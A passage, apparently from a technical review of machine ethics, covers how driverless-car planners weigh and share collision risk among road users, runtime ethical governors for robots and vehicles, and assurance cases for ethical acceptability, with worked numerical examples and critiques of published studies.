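where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s runs into a cyclist riding the same way at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,600 × 5 = 4.7 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s. A curve fitted to American crash records converts these figures into harm, with separate settings for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age and gender, in line with the German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics.

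The planner calculates a person's risk at each moment by multiplying probability by harm, then keeps the highest value along the path. It therefore assigns a cyclist the same risk whether the car passes quickly or stays alongside for two seconds, as long as the highest value is the same.

The maximum acceptable risk can rule out whole manoeuvres. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with lorries approaching. The car overtook when there was no limit, but stayed behind the scooter when the limit was one in ten million. If no path meets the limit, the planner chooses among the remaining paths by risk alone, ignoring time and comfort. This exception is hard to avoid because a moving car needs some path to follow.

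### Four terms in one score

Suppose *n* road users, including the car, face risks *R*₁ to *R*ₙ and possible harms *H*₁ to *H*ₙ. The score uses four terms.

- Total risk, *T* = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n*. This is the utilitarian idea of doing the least harm overall. Dividing by *n* turns the total into an average.
- Equality, *E* = the sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs. This is the average gap between two people's risks, and it encodes equal treatment.
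- Worst-off, *W* = (the largest *H*ᵢ)^γ. This term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. It ignores probability, so the exponent γ, which is at least 1, scales it down to a size comparable with the others.
- Responsibility, *F* = (*r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ)/*n*, where *r* is a person's share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

The planner combines them as

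risk score = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*W* − *w*₁*F*,

and for valid paths it adds costs for lost time and discomfort.

Geisslinger and colleagues divide by *n* so that the balance between the principles does not shift with the number of road users. As a side effect, a cyclist who faces a risk of 0.01 while everyone else's is near zero adds 0.005 to *T* when two road users are present but only 0.001 when ten are. The penalty for delay does not shrink in the same way, so on a busy street the cyclist's safety counts for less against the passengers' time.

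### A choice between two paths

Suppose the car can pass a cyclist in two ways, nobody is at fault, and the worst possible injury is the same either way, so *W* does not affect the choice.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Car's risk | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Sum of risks | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Average, *T* | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Gap, *E* | 0.008 | 0 |
| Score with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
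| Score with *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 0.5 | 0.0065 | 0.003 |

A planner that minimises only total risk chooses A, although the cyclist then bears nine times the car's risk. With an equality weight of 0.5, it chooses B. If the weights on total risk and equality sum to 1, the planner switches from A to B at an equality weight of one-ninth, so a mild preference for equality is enough to change the choice in this example.

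A strong preference for equal risk can favour a path that endangers one party more without making the other safer. Suppose B is blocked and the only alternative to A is path C, which gives both parties a risk of 0.009. At equal weights, C is preferred because it scores 0.0045, lower than A's 0.0065. The car's passengers would face nine times the risk they face on A, and the cyclist would be no safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two road users, it can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on total risk.

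### Who chooses the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and said that the real values should come from a social consensus. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey to see what people would choose. Each of its nine questions showed two imaginary people and two options, with a collision probability and a level of harm for each person. Respondents did not know which person they would be, an arrangement borrowed from Rawls.

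Geisslinger analysed answers from 247 of the 273 participants, after removing those who had answered any question in under two seconds. Their answers implied average weights of about 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off and 12% for equality. A mixture of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of respondents, compared with about 7% if they had answered at random. The principles therefore seem to describe how these people think about such choices. But four-fifths of the respondents were men, most were in their twenties and most were German, and their weights varied widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus because nobody asked respondents whether they could accept it.

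The EU expert group recommended giving users a choice, and Geisslinger suggests that manufacturers might one day offer different ethical settings. Such a choice seems unwise without narrow limits. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that protected its own passengers. A cyclist beside the car would bear the consequences of a setting that somebody else had bought. Paulo and Kirchmair, who criticise the planner, also argue that public preferences should count, in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews. A regulator could consult a more representative sample than the survey's and set the weights for every manufacturer.

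### Discounting the risk of people at fault

Subtracting *F* reduces the weight of a responsible person's risk in the total, to 70% of its usual value when *r* = 0.3. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Mobileye model, uses fault to decide whether a car drove properly, but here fault reduces the protection a person gets.

Geisslinger and colleagues propose three grounds for assigning responsibility. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner computes the area each road user could legally reach, and a cyclist counts as responsible if a collision would happen outside the cyclist's area. The second is the danger a vehicle brings to the road, so heavier motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility. The third is how much room a road user has to avoid the crash, which usually makes the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision.

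They argue that people should not have to bear risks that others create, and that pedestrians might otherwise step out in front of driverless cars, knowing the cars will stop. If the cyclist in the example above has run a red light, the planner, using the survey's weights, still takes path B when *r* is small. Once *r* exceeds about 0.54, it takes path A, which leaves the cyclist with the higher risk.

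The formula in the 2022 preprint had a dangerous flaw because it divided the total-risk term by *n* but not the sum of *r* × *R* that it subtracted. If *r* was above 0.5 with two road users, or above 0.1 with ten, the two terms together would have improved the score whenever the responsible person's risk increased. In the thesis, Geisslinger warns that such a planner could deliberately endanger someone at fault, and prevents this by dividing by *n*.

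The corrected term is still hard to justify in practice. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and a car can rarely distinguish the two. The planner may also assign responsibility to the wrong person, such as a driver who seems to be breaking the rules but is swerving to avoid a vehicle that the planner cannot detect. The deterrent works only if people learn that cars protect wrongdoers less, and small children will not learn this. Nobody has set values for *r*, and the team did not test the term because the road users in its simulations could not react to the car.

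### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The team ran its planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The figures below are from Geisslinger's later run with the survey weights. They add up the harm from all simulated crashes, so they can be read roughly as expected serious injuries. The figures for other vehicles are the thesis's totals for all other road users minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

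| What the planner minimises | Car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Its own risk ("selfish") | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

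Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%, but raised harm to the car's passengers by 6% and to people in other vehicles by 34%. The people in other vehicles bore about twice as much of the extra harm as the car's passengers, though they had not chosen to ride in the car. Geisslinger describes the result as shifting harm from vulnerable road users to the car, which omits the harm shifted to people in other vehicles.

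Almost all the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists came from counting everybody's risk. The planner that minimised only total risk reduced their harm from 3.41 to 1.58. Adding the equality and worst-off terms reduced it by another 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Differences this small may be noise, since there were few crashes.

A planner that used only the worst-off principle caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, presumably because it avoids the most severe possible injury even when a lesser one is much more likely. Yet survey respondents gave the principle about a third of the weight. They were judging pairs of imaginary people with stated probabilities, and could not have seen how it would perform over thousands of traffic decisions.

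Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a much larger reduction than any change in the weights between total risk and the combined score produced. Tightening the limit to one in a million raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the simulation, in which a car that slows down may be hit by traffic that cannot brake for it.

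### Principles out of context

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another.

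The worst-off term illustrates the problem of context. Rawls proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions, which shape people's prospects over whole lives. The planner applies it to the worst injury that might occur in the next two seconds. Someone could accept Rawls's theory of justice and still reject this term, and the simulation results are a good reason to do so.

Geisslinger's thesis acknowledges that the principles conflict and gives this as the reason for combining them, since relying on any one alone leads to bad choices. A vehicle following only the equality principle would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. A vehicle that only gave priority to the worst-off would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of maximal harm for each person. The conflicts also occur in traffic. In some of the 2,000 scenarios,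 the paths selected under different principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

This answers the objection that the designers overlooked the conflict, but it does not show that a weighted sum resolves the conflict fairly. Someone who sees equality as a limit on what the car may do, rather than as one good among several, will not accept a weighted sum, however much weight equality is given.

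### Egoistic, altruistic and collective risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's own viewpoint. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, while the other driver does not know it is coming. The two parties can also differ in how badly a crash would hurt them. The planner does use the same collision probability for both, but its harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are only half right that it captures neither difference.

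The planner calculates two risks for the car and each other road user. One combines the car's uncertainty about the other road user with the severity of a crash for the car. The other combines that road user's uncertainty about the car with the severity of a crash for them. An *egoistic* planner minimises the average risk to the car, an *altruistic* one minimises the average risk to others, and a *collective* one minimises the mean of these two averages. Each also tries to keep the car to its route and target speed.

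They tested the three versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7% more risk and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Overall risk was the same or lower. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger and did not consistently make others much safer than the collective version did.

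At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before the other vehicles arrived, while the collective car let one of them pass first. The collective planner is not always more cautious. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could predict its behavior well. When those drivers were less sure what it would do, it waited for a larger gap behind both vehicles.

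That behaviour is sensible if the car can accurately estimate how well other drivers can predict it. Models that estimate other people's uncertainty are at an early stage, so in these tests the researchers assigned a low, moderate or high level of uncertainty by hand and gave every road user in a scenario the same one. A real car that overestimated how predictable it was would move into tight gaps and frighten or hit people who did not expect it.

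The other road users also did not react. A human driver at the T-junction might have braked for the egoistic car, or sped up to stop it from turning. The percentages are based on the planner's own estimate of risk, not on crashes. They are useful for showing that sharing risk adds fairly little to the car's risk according to that estimate, but they cannot show how many injuries it would prevent.

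### Learned planners and strict priority

A planner can also learn to share risk through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) rewarded the planner for progress, steady speed and reaching its destination, and penalized it for crashes. Separately, they required it to keep an ethical cost below a cap. That cost used the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but not its term for responsibility.

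Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 others. Average risk to other road users was 0.071 with the strictest cap, 0.099 for a version that counted only the car's risk, and 0.398 for one with no ethical cost. On a two-way road with a congested oncoming lane, the ethical version stayed behind a cyclist whom the standard version tried to squeeze past.

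Li and Okhrin also report that protecting others made the car itself safer. Its own risk was 0.029 in the ethical version and 0.041 in the selfish one. This held for the two stricter caps, but at the loosest cap the selfish car had the lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. In Geisslinger's simulations, protecting others also slightly increased the risk to the car. These results give some support to the idea that considerate driving makes the car safer, but not enough to rely on it.

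A learned planner allows less control over individual decisions because the cap applies to the expected cost over a whole drive, so many uneventful minutes can offset one dangerous pass. The Munich planner, by contrast, checks every path against its maximum acceptable risk, and an investigator can look up the scores that led it to choose one path over another.

Strict-priority planners use no weights. Li and Okhrin describe one that ranks road users, much as a rulebook ranks rules, and minimises their collision risks in order of rank. In the earlier example, the car takes path B if the cyclist ranks first and path A if the car ranks first.

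The drawback is that the planner would accept a large increase in one road user's risk for a tiny reduction in the risk to someone ranked higher. With the cyclist ranked first, it would reject B in favour of a path that lowered the cyclist's risk from 0.006 to 0.0059 but raised the car's from 0.006 to 0.5. Developers could treat tiny differences as ties, but they would then have to decide how tiny, which requires much of the judgement that the ranking was supposed to replace.

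### How estimation errors become unfair

All these planners distribute estimated risk, so a systematic error in the estimates changes who is protected. If the software in the two-path example underestimates the cyclist's risk by a factor of three, perhaps because it predicts that cyclists will hold a straight line, it estimates risks of 0.001 and 0.003 on path A, and 0.006 and 0.002 on path B. With equal weights on total risk and equality, A scores 0.002 and B scores 0.004. The planner takes A, the path that equality was supposed to rule out, and its records make the choice look reasonably fair.

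Tolksdorf and colleagues found such errors when they used the Munich team's prediction network, which often produced physically impossible forecasts and was overconfident about the first moments ahead. They substituted a simpler model whenever a forecast required too much acceleration. Geisslinger notes that the network also assigns some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, and so underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. Li and Okhrin predicted the movements of vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they used the recorded future positions with some random noise added. Their risk figures therefore depend on unusually good knowledge of the people who are often hardest to predict.

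Harm estimates can be biased too. The American crash data suggested that being hit on the driver's side is worse than being hit on the passenger's side, but only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's often is not. A planner that used the raw result would have been biased toward hitting cars on the passenger's side, so the Munich team set the estimated harm equal for both sides. Leaving out a relevant factor, such as age, can also bias the estimates. An older pedestrian is more likely to be badly hurt by the same impact, so a model that ignores age underestimates that person's risk, and the planner may leave too little room.

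Simulation is well suited to finding some of these faults. Researchers can change one term, replay the same traffic and see which road users gain or lose. This method revealed the weakness of the worst-off principle. The selfish and ethical paths looked almost identical in any single scenario, so watching a few drives would not have shown the difference. Researchers could also introduce errors deliberately, such as making cyclists harder to predict than cars, and measure how much the harm shifts.

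Simulation cannot measure the real rate of injury, because the scenarios overrepresent danger and the traffic does not respond. The Munich prototype had not run on a real vehicle when Geisslinger submitted the thesis. Of the computing time that the planner added, scoring the ethical principles took about 0.1%, estimating collision probabilities and harm took about 62%, and checking for fixed obstacles such as road boundaries took 24%. Both Munich studies considered only uncertainty about where road users would go, and Li and Okhrin assumed that the car detects everyone around it correctly. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, none of the formulas includes an *R* for that person, and the planner distributes risk only among the other road users.

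## Enforcing norms while the system runs

When engineers check a design, they must make assumptions about the system's surroundings, users and rules, any of which can change once the system is in service. A care robot may get a new patient who wants to exercise in silence, or a city may change a traffic law. The software changes too, as it did shortly before Waymo's school-bus violations.

Runtime enforcement means monitoring a system in operation and changing its actions when they would break a specified rule. A separate component, often called a governor, usually does this. It checks each action the main software has selected against the rule and the current situation, and permits, blocks or replaces it. The governor can be small enough to verify even if the main software contains neural networks that nobody can check completely. A governor with the rule "do not move while the stop arm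 is out" could have kept Waymo's cars stopped when their main software computed that they were blocking the school bus.

### Vetoing, rescuing and proving

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an ethical governor for armed robots in 2009. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor intercepts any proposal to use lethal force, gathers evidence about the target, and tests the proposal against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the proposal passes, the governor looks for a weapon and a release position that limit collateral damage.

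In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. This showed that software can apply such a ban once it has a correct description of the scene. Arkin's team supplied that description in advance, but in a real war, identifying people correctly is one of the hardest parts of the task.

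A governor that can only veto actions cannot help somebody who is about to come to harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine". Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible moves and predicts what would happen to the robot and to others over the next ten seconds. If a person is walking towards a hole, for example, it scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (a fall), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

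| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here means moving ahead and to the right and bumping into them.

In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person, and the first robot diverted it from the hole in every run. With two stand-ins heading for the hole, the first robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the robot could change its decision every half second, so it kept switching between the two. Making it stick to its first choice would probably have saved more of them, but a robot that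 does so responds more slowly to new information. The experiment relied on an external tracking system to locate the robots, and the team had programmed the hole into the simulator.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine its choices. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, making 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, in total. In every case, the engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too.

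They also placed the robot on a five-by-five grid with two humans and a hole. They proved that neither human ever fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a clear path to that person. Yet the second human fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The engine had the right priorities, but it evaluated only one action at a time and so did not account for how a harmless move might rule out a later rescue.

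Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, tested a software agent on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. They proved, with a similar qualification, that the agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". These beliefs are stored statements about the world and may be false.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combined simulation and verification on physical robots. They added a planner that can propose new actions when the existing options are poor, and a log for later investigation. They think verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. Winfield wrote in July 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years.

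### One rule in a training session

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built to enforce SLEEC rules. Their example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. If a patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot must show the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

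- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its tablet how they would like to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten squats, the robot has already encouraged them, and they say their knee hurts. The enforcer then goes through four steps.

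1. **Monitor.** It collects data from the robot's camera, its speech recognition and the patient's smartwatch, and turns them into true-or-false conditions such as "did too few repetitions".
2. **Analyse.** Because a condition has changed, it runs an executable model of the rules and finds that the main condition and all three exceptions hold.
3. **Plan.** The model returns two obligations, which are to suspend the session and to alert the nurse.
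4. **Execute.** It converts these into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which gives them priority over whatever it had planned.

Developers can upload a new set of rules while the robot is working, without rewriting its other software. This makes the robot easier to adapt to a new patient, but the new rules need the same checks as the old ones. The team uses simulation and automated review to find faults, such as simultaneous orders to open and close a door.

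### What the 750 tests measured

The team wrote nine rules for the robot and generated 750 test cases with random conditions. The enforcer produced the expected obligation in all 750. The robot received the obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and communication and processing around the model took most of the rest.

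Another 5,500 tests used 110 artificial rulesets, the largest of which had 60 rules with 20 clauses each. Evaluation time grew almost with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluating a ruleset about as large as one for a driverless car in earlier research took around 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for rulesets of the size people have written so far.

A test program supplied the conditions directly, so the tests did not measure whether the robot can recognise a patient in pain. The program ran on a small wheeled robot, partly to keep real sensor readings from interfering. The team also demonstrated the training rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet implement time limits such as the one-minute rest.

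The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the enforcer would score just as well on a bad rule as on a good one. The training rule is an example. In the code that De Sanctis and colleagues published, an exception takes effect only if all earlier exceptions also hold, so a patient who has stopped because of a physical problem gets the following responses.

| Enough repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Robot's response |
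|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| No | No | Encourages the patient to continue |
| Yes | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

The nurse hears about the problem in only one of the four possible combinations. De Sanctis and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted the robot to try encouragement before interrupting a session, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a patient who finishes every squat with a sore knee would still get another exercise. The mealtime rule has the same structure, so it alerts the nurse directly to a risk of dangerously low blood sugar only if the patient is in REM sleep.

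The SLEEC language that Getir Yaman and colleagues use would treat the training rule differently. In that language, the last exception that applies takes precedence even if the earlier ones don't hold, so the robot would alert the nurse in all four combinations. A team that checked the rule with their tool and enforced it with SLEEC@run.time could end up with a robot that behaves differently from the one it checked.

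Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally correct. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. Their comments led to improvements, such as having the robot ask permission to leave the door open when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. One expert also helped draft a rule under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising. The patients in this scenario have diabetes, and tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar. A diabetes nurse might well have asked for a glucose check first, especially since the robot already receives glucose data from the smartwatch.

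### A learned governor for robot arms

Somebody has to write each SLEEC rule in advance. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor*, instead trained a small language model on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their governor reads a written description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. It then calculates

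risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*,

where *m* is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and *V* is the variance of those two probabilities. If the risk is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a "safe pose".

The second and third terms, which are meant to account for uncertainty, make no real difference to the decision. Because the model has only two classes, all three terms depend on *p* alone, and the total always rises with *p*. It is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, 0.40 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.59 when *p* is 0.9. Any threshold on the risk score is therefore equivalent to some threshold on *p*.

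The model classified about 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones (about a third) and rejected 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (more than a fifth). During training, its error kept falling on the training examples but rose on other examples, a sign that it was memorising. Today's much stronger language models would probably do better.

A better model would still have only the information in the description. For example, "Move the box to the shelf" is harmless unless somebody's hand is in the way. The developers acknowledge this limitation and intend the governor to supplement ordinary physical safety controls. They tested it only on simulated tasks. The only symbolic step in their published algorithm is the comparison with the threshold, although they describe the system as combining learning with symbolic verification.

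The two systems have opposite weaknesses. SLEEC@run.time applied its rules without error in testing but does nothing about situations its rules omit. The learned governor can assess a task nobody anticipated, but it makes many mistakes and provides no rule to explain its decisions. GenEth, an older system that Dennis and Fisher review, falls between them because it learns from ethicists' judgements about pairs of options but produces an explicit principle that people can inspect.

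### Misreading the situation

A governor can apply a correct rule to an incorrect description of the scene. In the case of the sore knee, the robot has to sense that the patient has stopped, did too few squats and has a physical problem. If it detects each of these 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it detects all three 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. It would fail to alert the nurse in about one such case in seven, even if the enforcer works correctly.

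Sharing sensors between the governor and the main software makes this worse, because both will miss the same things. In the Austin incident, a governor that relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer would have let the Waymo car pass the school bus.

Dennis and Fisher propose separate modules to interpret evidence on matters such as safety and privacy, with a single arbiter to apply the rules. Engineers could then measure each module's error rate and verify the arbiter separately. The modules would need to work quite differently. A simulator can predict a collision, for example, but it can't establish whether a robot is undermining someone's autonomy.

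Tests on physical machines are also necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of a robot arm for capturing space debris. The arm's runtime monitors detected faults that engineers deliberately introduced, but the physical tests also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

### Intervening too late

The acceptable delay depends on the machine. A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters in a training session, but a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. In the half second between a consequence engine's decisions, the car travels about seven metres.

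The 76 milliseconds also end when the robot receives its new obligation, before it acts on it. As De Sanctis and colleagues explain, a robot must be in a stable state before it can safely switch tasks. A robot helping a patient to stand cannot let go to fetch a nurse. A governor could intervene earlier, but it would have to predict further ahead and would probably raise more false alarms.

### When stopping creates a new hazard

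Blocking an action is fairly safe for a weapon, because holding fire usually leaves other options open, but it is much less safe for a car in traffic. If a governor blocks a driverless car from driving through the tape at an emergency scene, the car might stop in the only open lane and obstruct a fire engine that arrives behind it. The governor would have correctly prevented a violation but created another hazard. San Francisco's fire department has reported many robotaxis stopped in its way, although nobody has shown that a governor of this kind caused those incidents. A robot arm's "safe pose" can also be dangerous if the arm is holding a hot pan over someone's lap.

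Engineers should therefore have the governor test its fallback as it would any other action, and give the governor several fallbacks to choose from. A car might pull into a side street, or stop only where it leaves enough room for a fire engine.

Looking further ahead would also help, but the number of sequences to simulate grows quickly. With 30 possible moves at each step, there are 900 two-step sequences and 27,000 three-step ones. Winfield's robot would take at least 15 seconds to simulate 900 sequences, so a practical governor would have to consider only the most plausible ones.

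The governor also has to keep running after the car has stopped, so that the car can move when it detects a siren. This requires an exception to the order to stay stopped, and the exception can cause new problems, as Waymo's feature for not blocking priority vehicles did.

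## Assurance cases for ethical acceptability

Rule checks, simulations and runtime monitors each provide evidence on a narrow question about an autonomous system. A city deciding whether to admit a driverless taxi service also needs to know what the results show together. Engineers combine such results into an argument that the system is safe, called a safety case. Several research groups want developers to argue for ethical acceptability in the same way. An argument of this kind, for any property, is called an assurance case.

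### Goal Structuring Notation

Disasters have often prompted industries to adopt safety cases. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of Britain's offshore oil industry, which did so after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed a way to draw the arguments as diagrams, called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its main elements are:

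- *goals*, the claims that the developer wants readers to accept
- *strategies*, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals
- *context*, which defines the words in a claim and the conditions in which it applies
- *solutions*, which refer to items of evidence

A developer might argue as follows that a driverless taxi obeys school-bus law:

- Goal 1: The taxi stays stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out.
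  - Context: the districts served, the buses used there and the state's traffic law.
  - Strategy: argue separately about each point at which the taxi could go wrong.
    - Goal 2: The taxi detects the stop arm. Solution: detection tests by day, at night and in rain.
    - Goal 3: The planner keeps the taxi still while it detects the arm. Solution: simulated encounters, including some with an ambulance behind.
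    - Goal 4: A remote assistant's mistake cannot release the taxi. Solution: trials in which assistants deliberately give wrong answers.

In a diagram, these would be boxes of different shapes joined by arrows. A reviewer can check them for gaps. If the developer had left out Goal 4, a reviewer might have asked what the taxi does when it is unsure, the situation that led to the violation in Austin.

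The evidence supports the goals but does not prove them, and the doubts accumulate. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of Goals 2 to 4, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 73% sure (0.9³) that all three hold. The boxes in the diagram do not show how strong the evidence under them is.

A single software release can also make a case out of date. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) therefore supplements the evidence for each claim with an indicator that shows when the claim may be false. For Goal 1, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses. If it exceeds its threshold, the operator has to respond, possibly by grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

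### Tracing a stated position into a vehicle

A safety case can succeed for a machine that benefits nobody, or one that benefits some people while endangering others. Replacing "safe" with "ethically acceptable" in the top goal means the argument has to address both problems. Somebody also has to define "acceptable" before evidence can support the claim.

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander leave most of the definition of ethical acceptability to the developer. They ask the developer to state an ethical position, justify it and show that the vehicle follows it. They recommend no particular position, but they assume that the developer complies with human rights law.

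Menon and Alexander start from a gap in British safety law. Several designs can each reduce total risk to as low as reasonably practicable but distribute it differently. Choosing between them is an ethical decision, but developers have had no standard place to record it. They propose recording it in a *risk profile*, which describes how the developer balances one risk against another. Two of the profiles they discuss are "fairness in improvement", which aims to reduce every risk by the same amount, and "fairness in outcome", which aims to reduce every risk to the same level. The figures below are hypothetical and show injuries per million trips.

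| Design | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Fairness in improvement | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Fairness in outcome | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A safety case that reported only the total would not distinguish the two improved designs. The risk profile shows the choice between them, which pedestrians might reasonably want to know about.

Suppose a developer decides that pedestrians should face no more risk than passengers. Menon and Alexander's template then requires a chain of claims:

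1. The engineers followed a professional code while developing the vehicle. Audit records could support this.
2. The developer has specified the position clearly, and it fits the law and social norms where the vehicle will drive.
3. The risk profile reflects the position, and the design requirements reflect the risk profile. For example, the vehicle must slow down near crossings and detect pedestrians from a certain distance.
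4. The finished vehicle meets those requirements in tests.
5. The developer looks for later behaviour that conflicts with the position, such as software that learns to pass closer to pedestrians, and corrects it.

The claim about professional conduct is separate because honest, careful engineers can still build an unfair vehicle, and a fair design offers little assurance if someone has falsified the test results. Serious concerns about conduct can stop the project at the outset. The team revisits the requirements if tests fail and the norms if a conflict is discovered in service.

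The chain helps reviewers find commitments that a developer has failed to carry out. If a company announces that it protects pedestrians equally but no design requirement mentions them, a reviewer can see where the commitment was dropped. The chain is much less useful when the commitment itself is unethical. A developer could decide to put passengers first, document the decision thoroughly and build the vehicle accordingly. In the European Union, the claim about legal compliance should then fail, because type-approval rules forbid putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it. Elsewhere, the outcome may depend on how the developer describes local norms.

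Menon and Alexander would at least require the developer to explain the risks to both passengers and pedestrians, since people cannot give informed consent to risks they don't know about. But pedestrians still have to cross the road, so an explanation doesn't give them a real choice about accepting the risk. Menon and Alexander left a worked case study and a full set of risk profiles to later research.

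### Benefit, harm and autonomy in PRAISE

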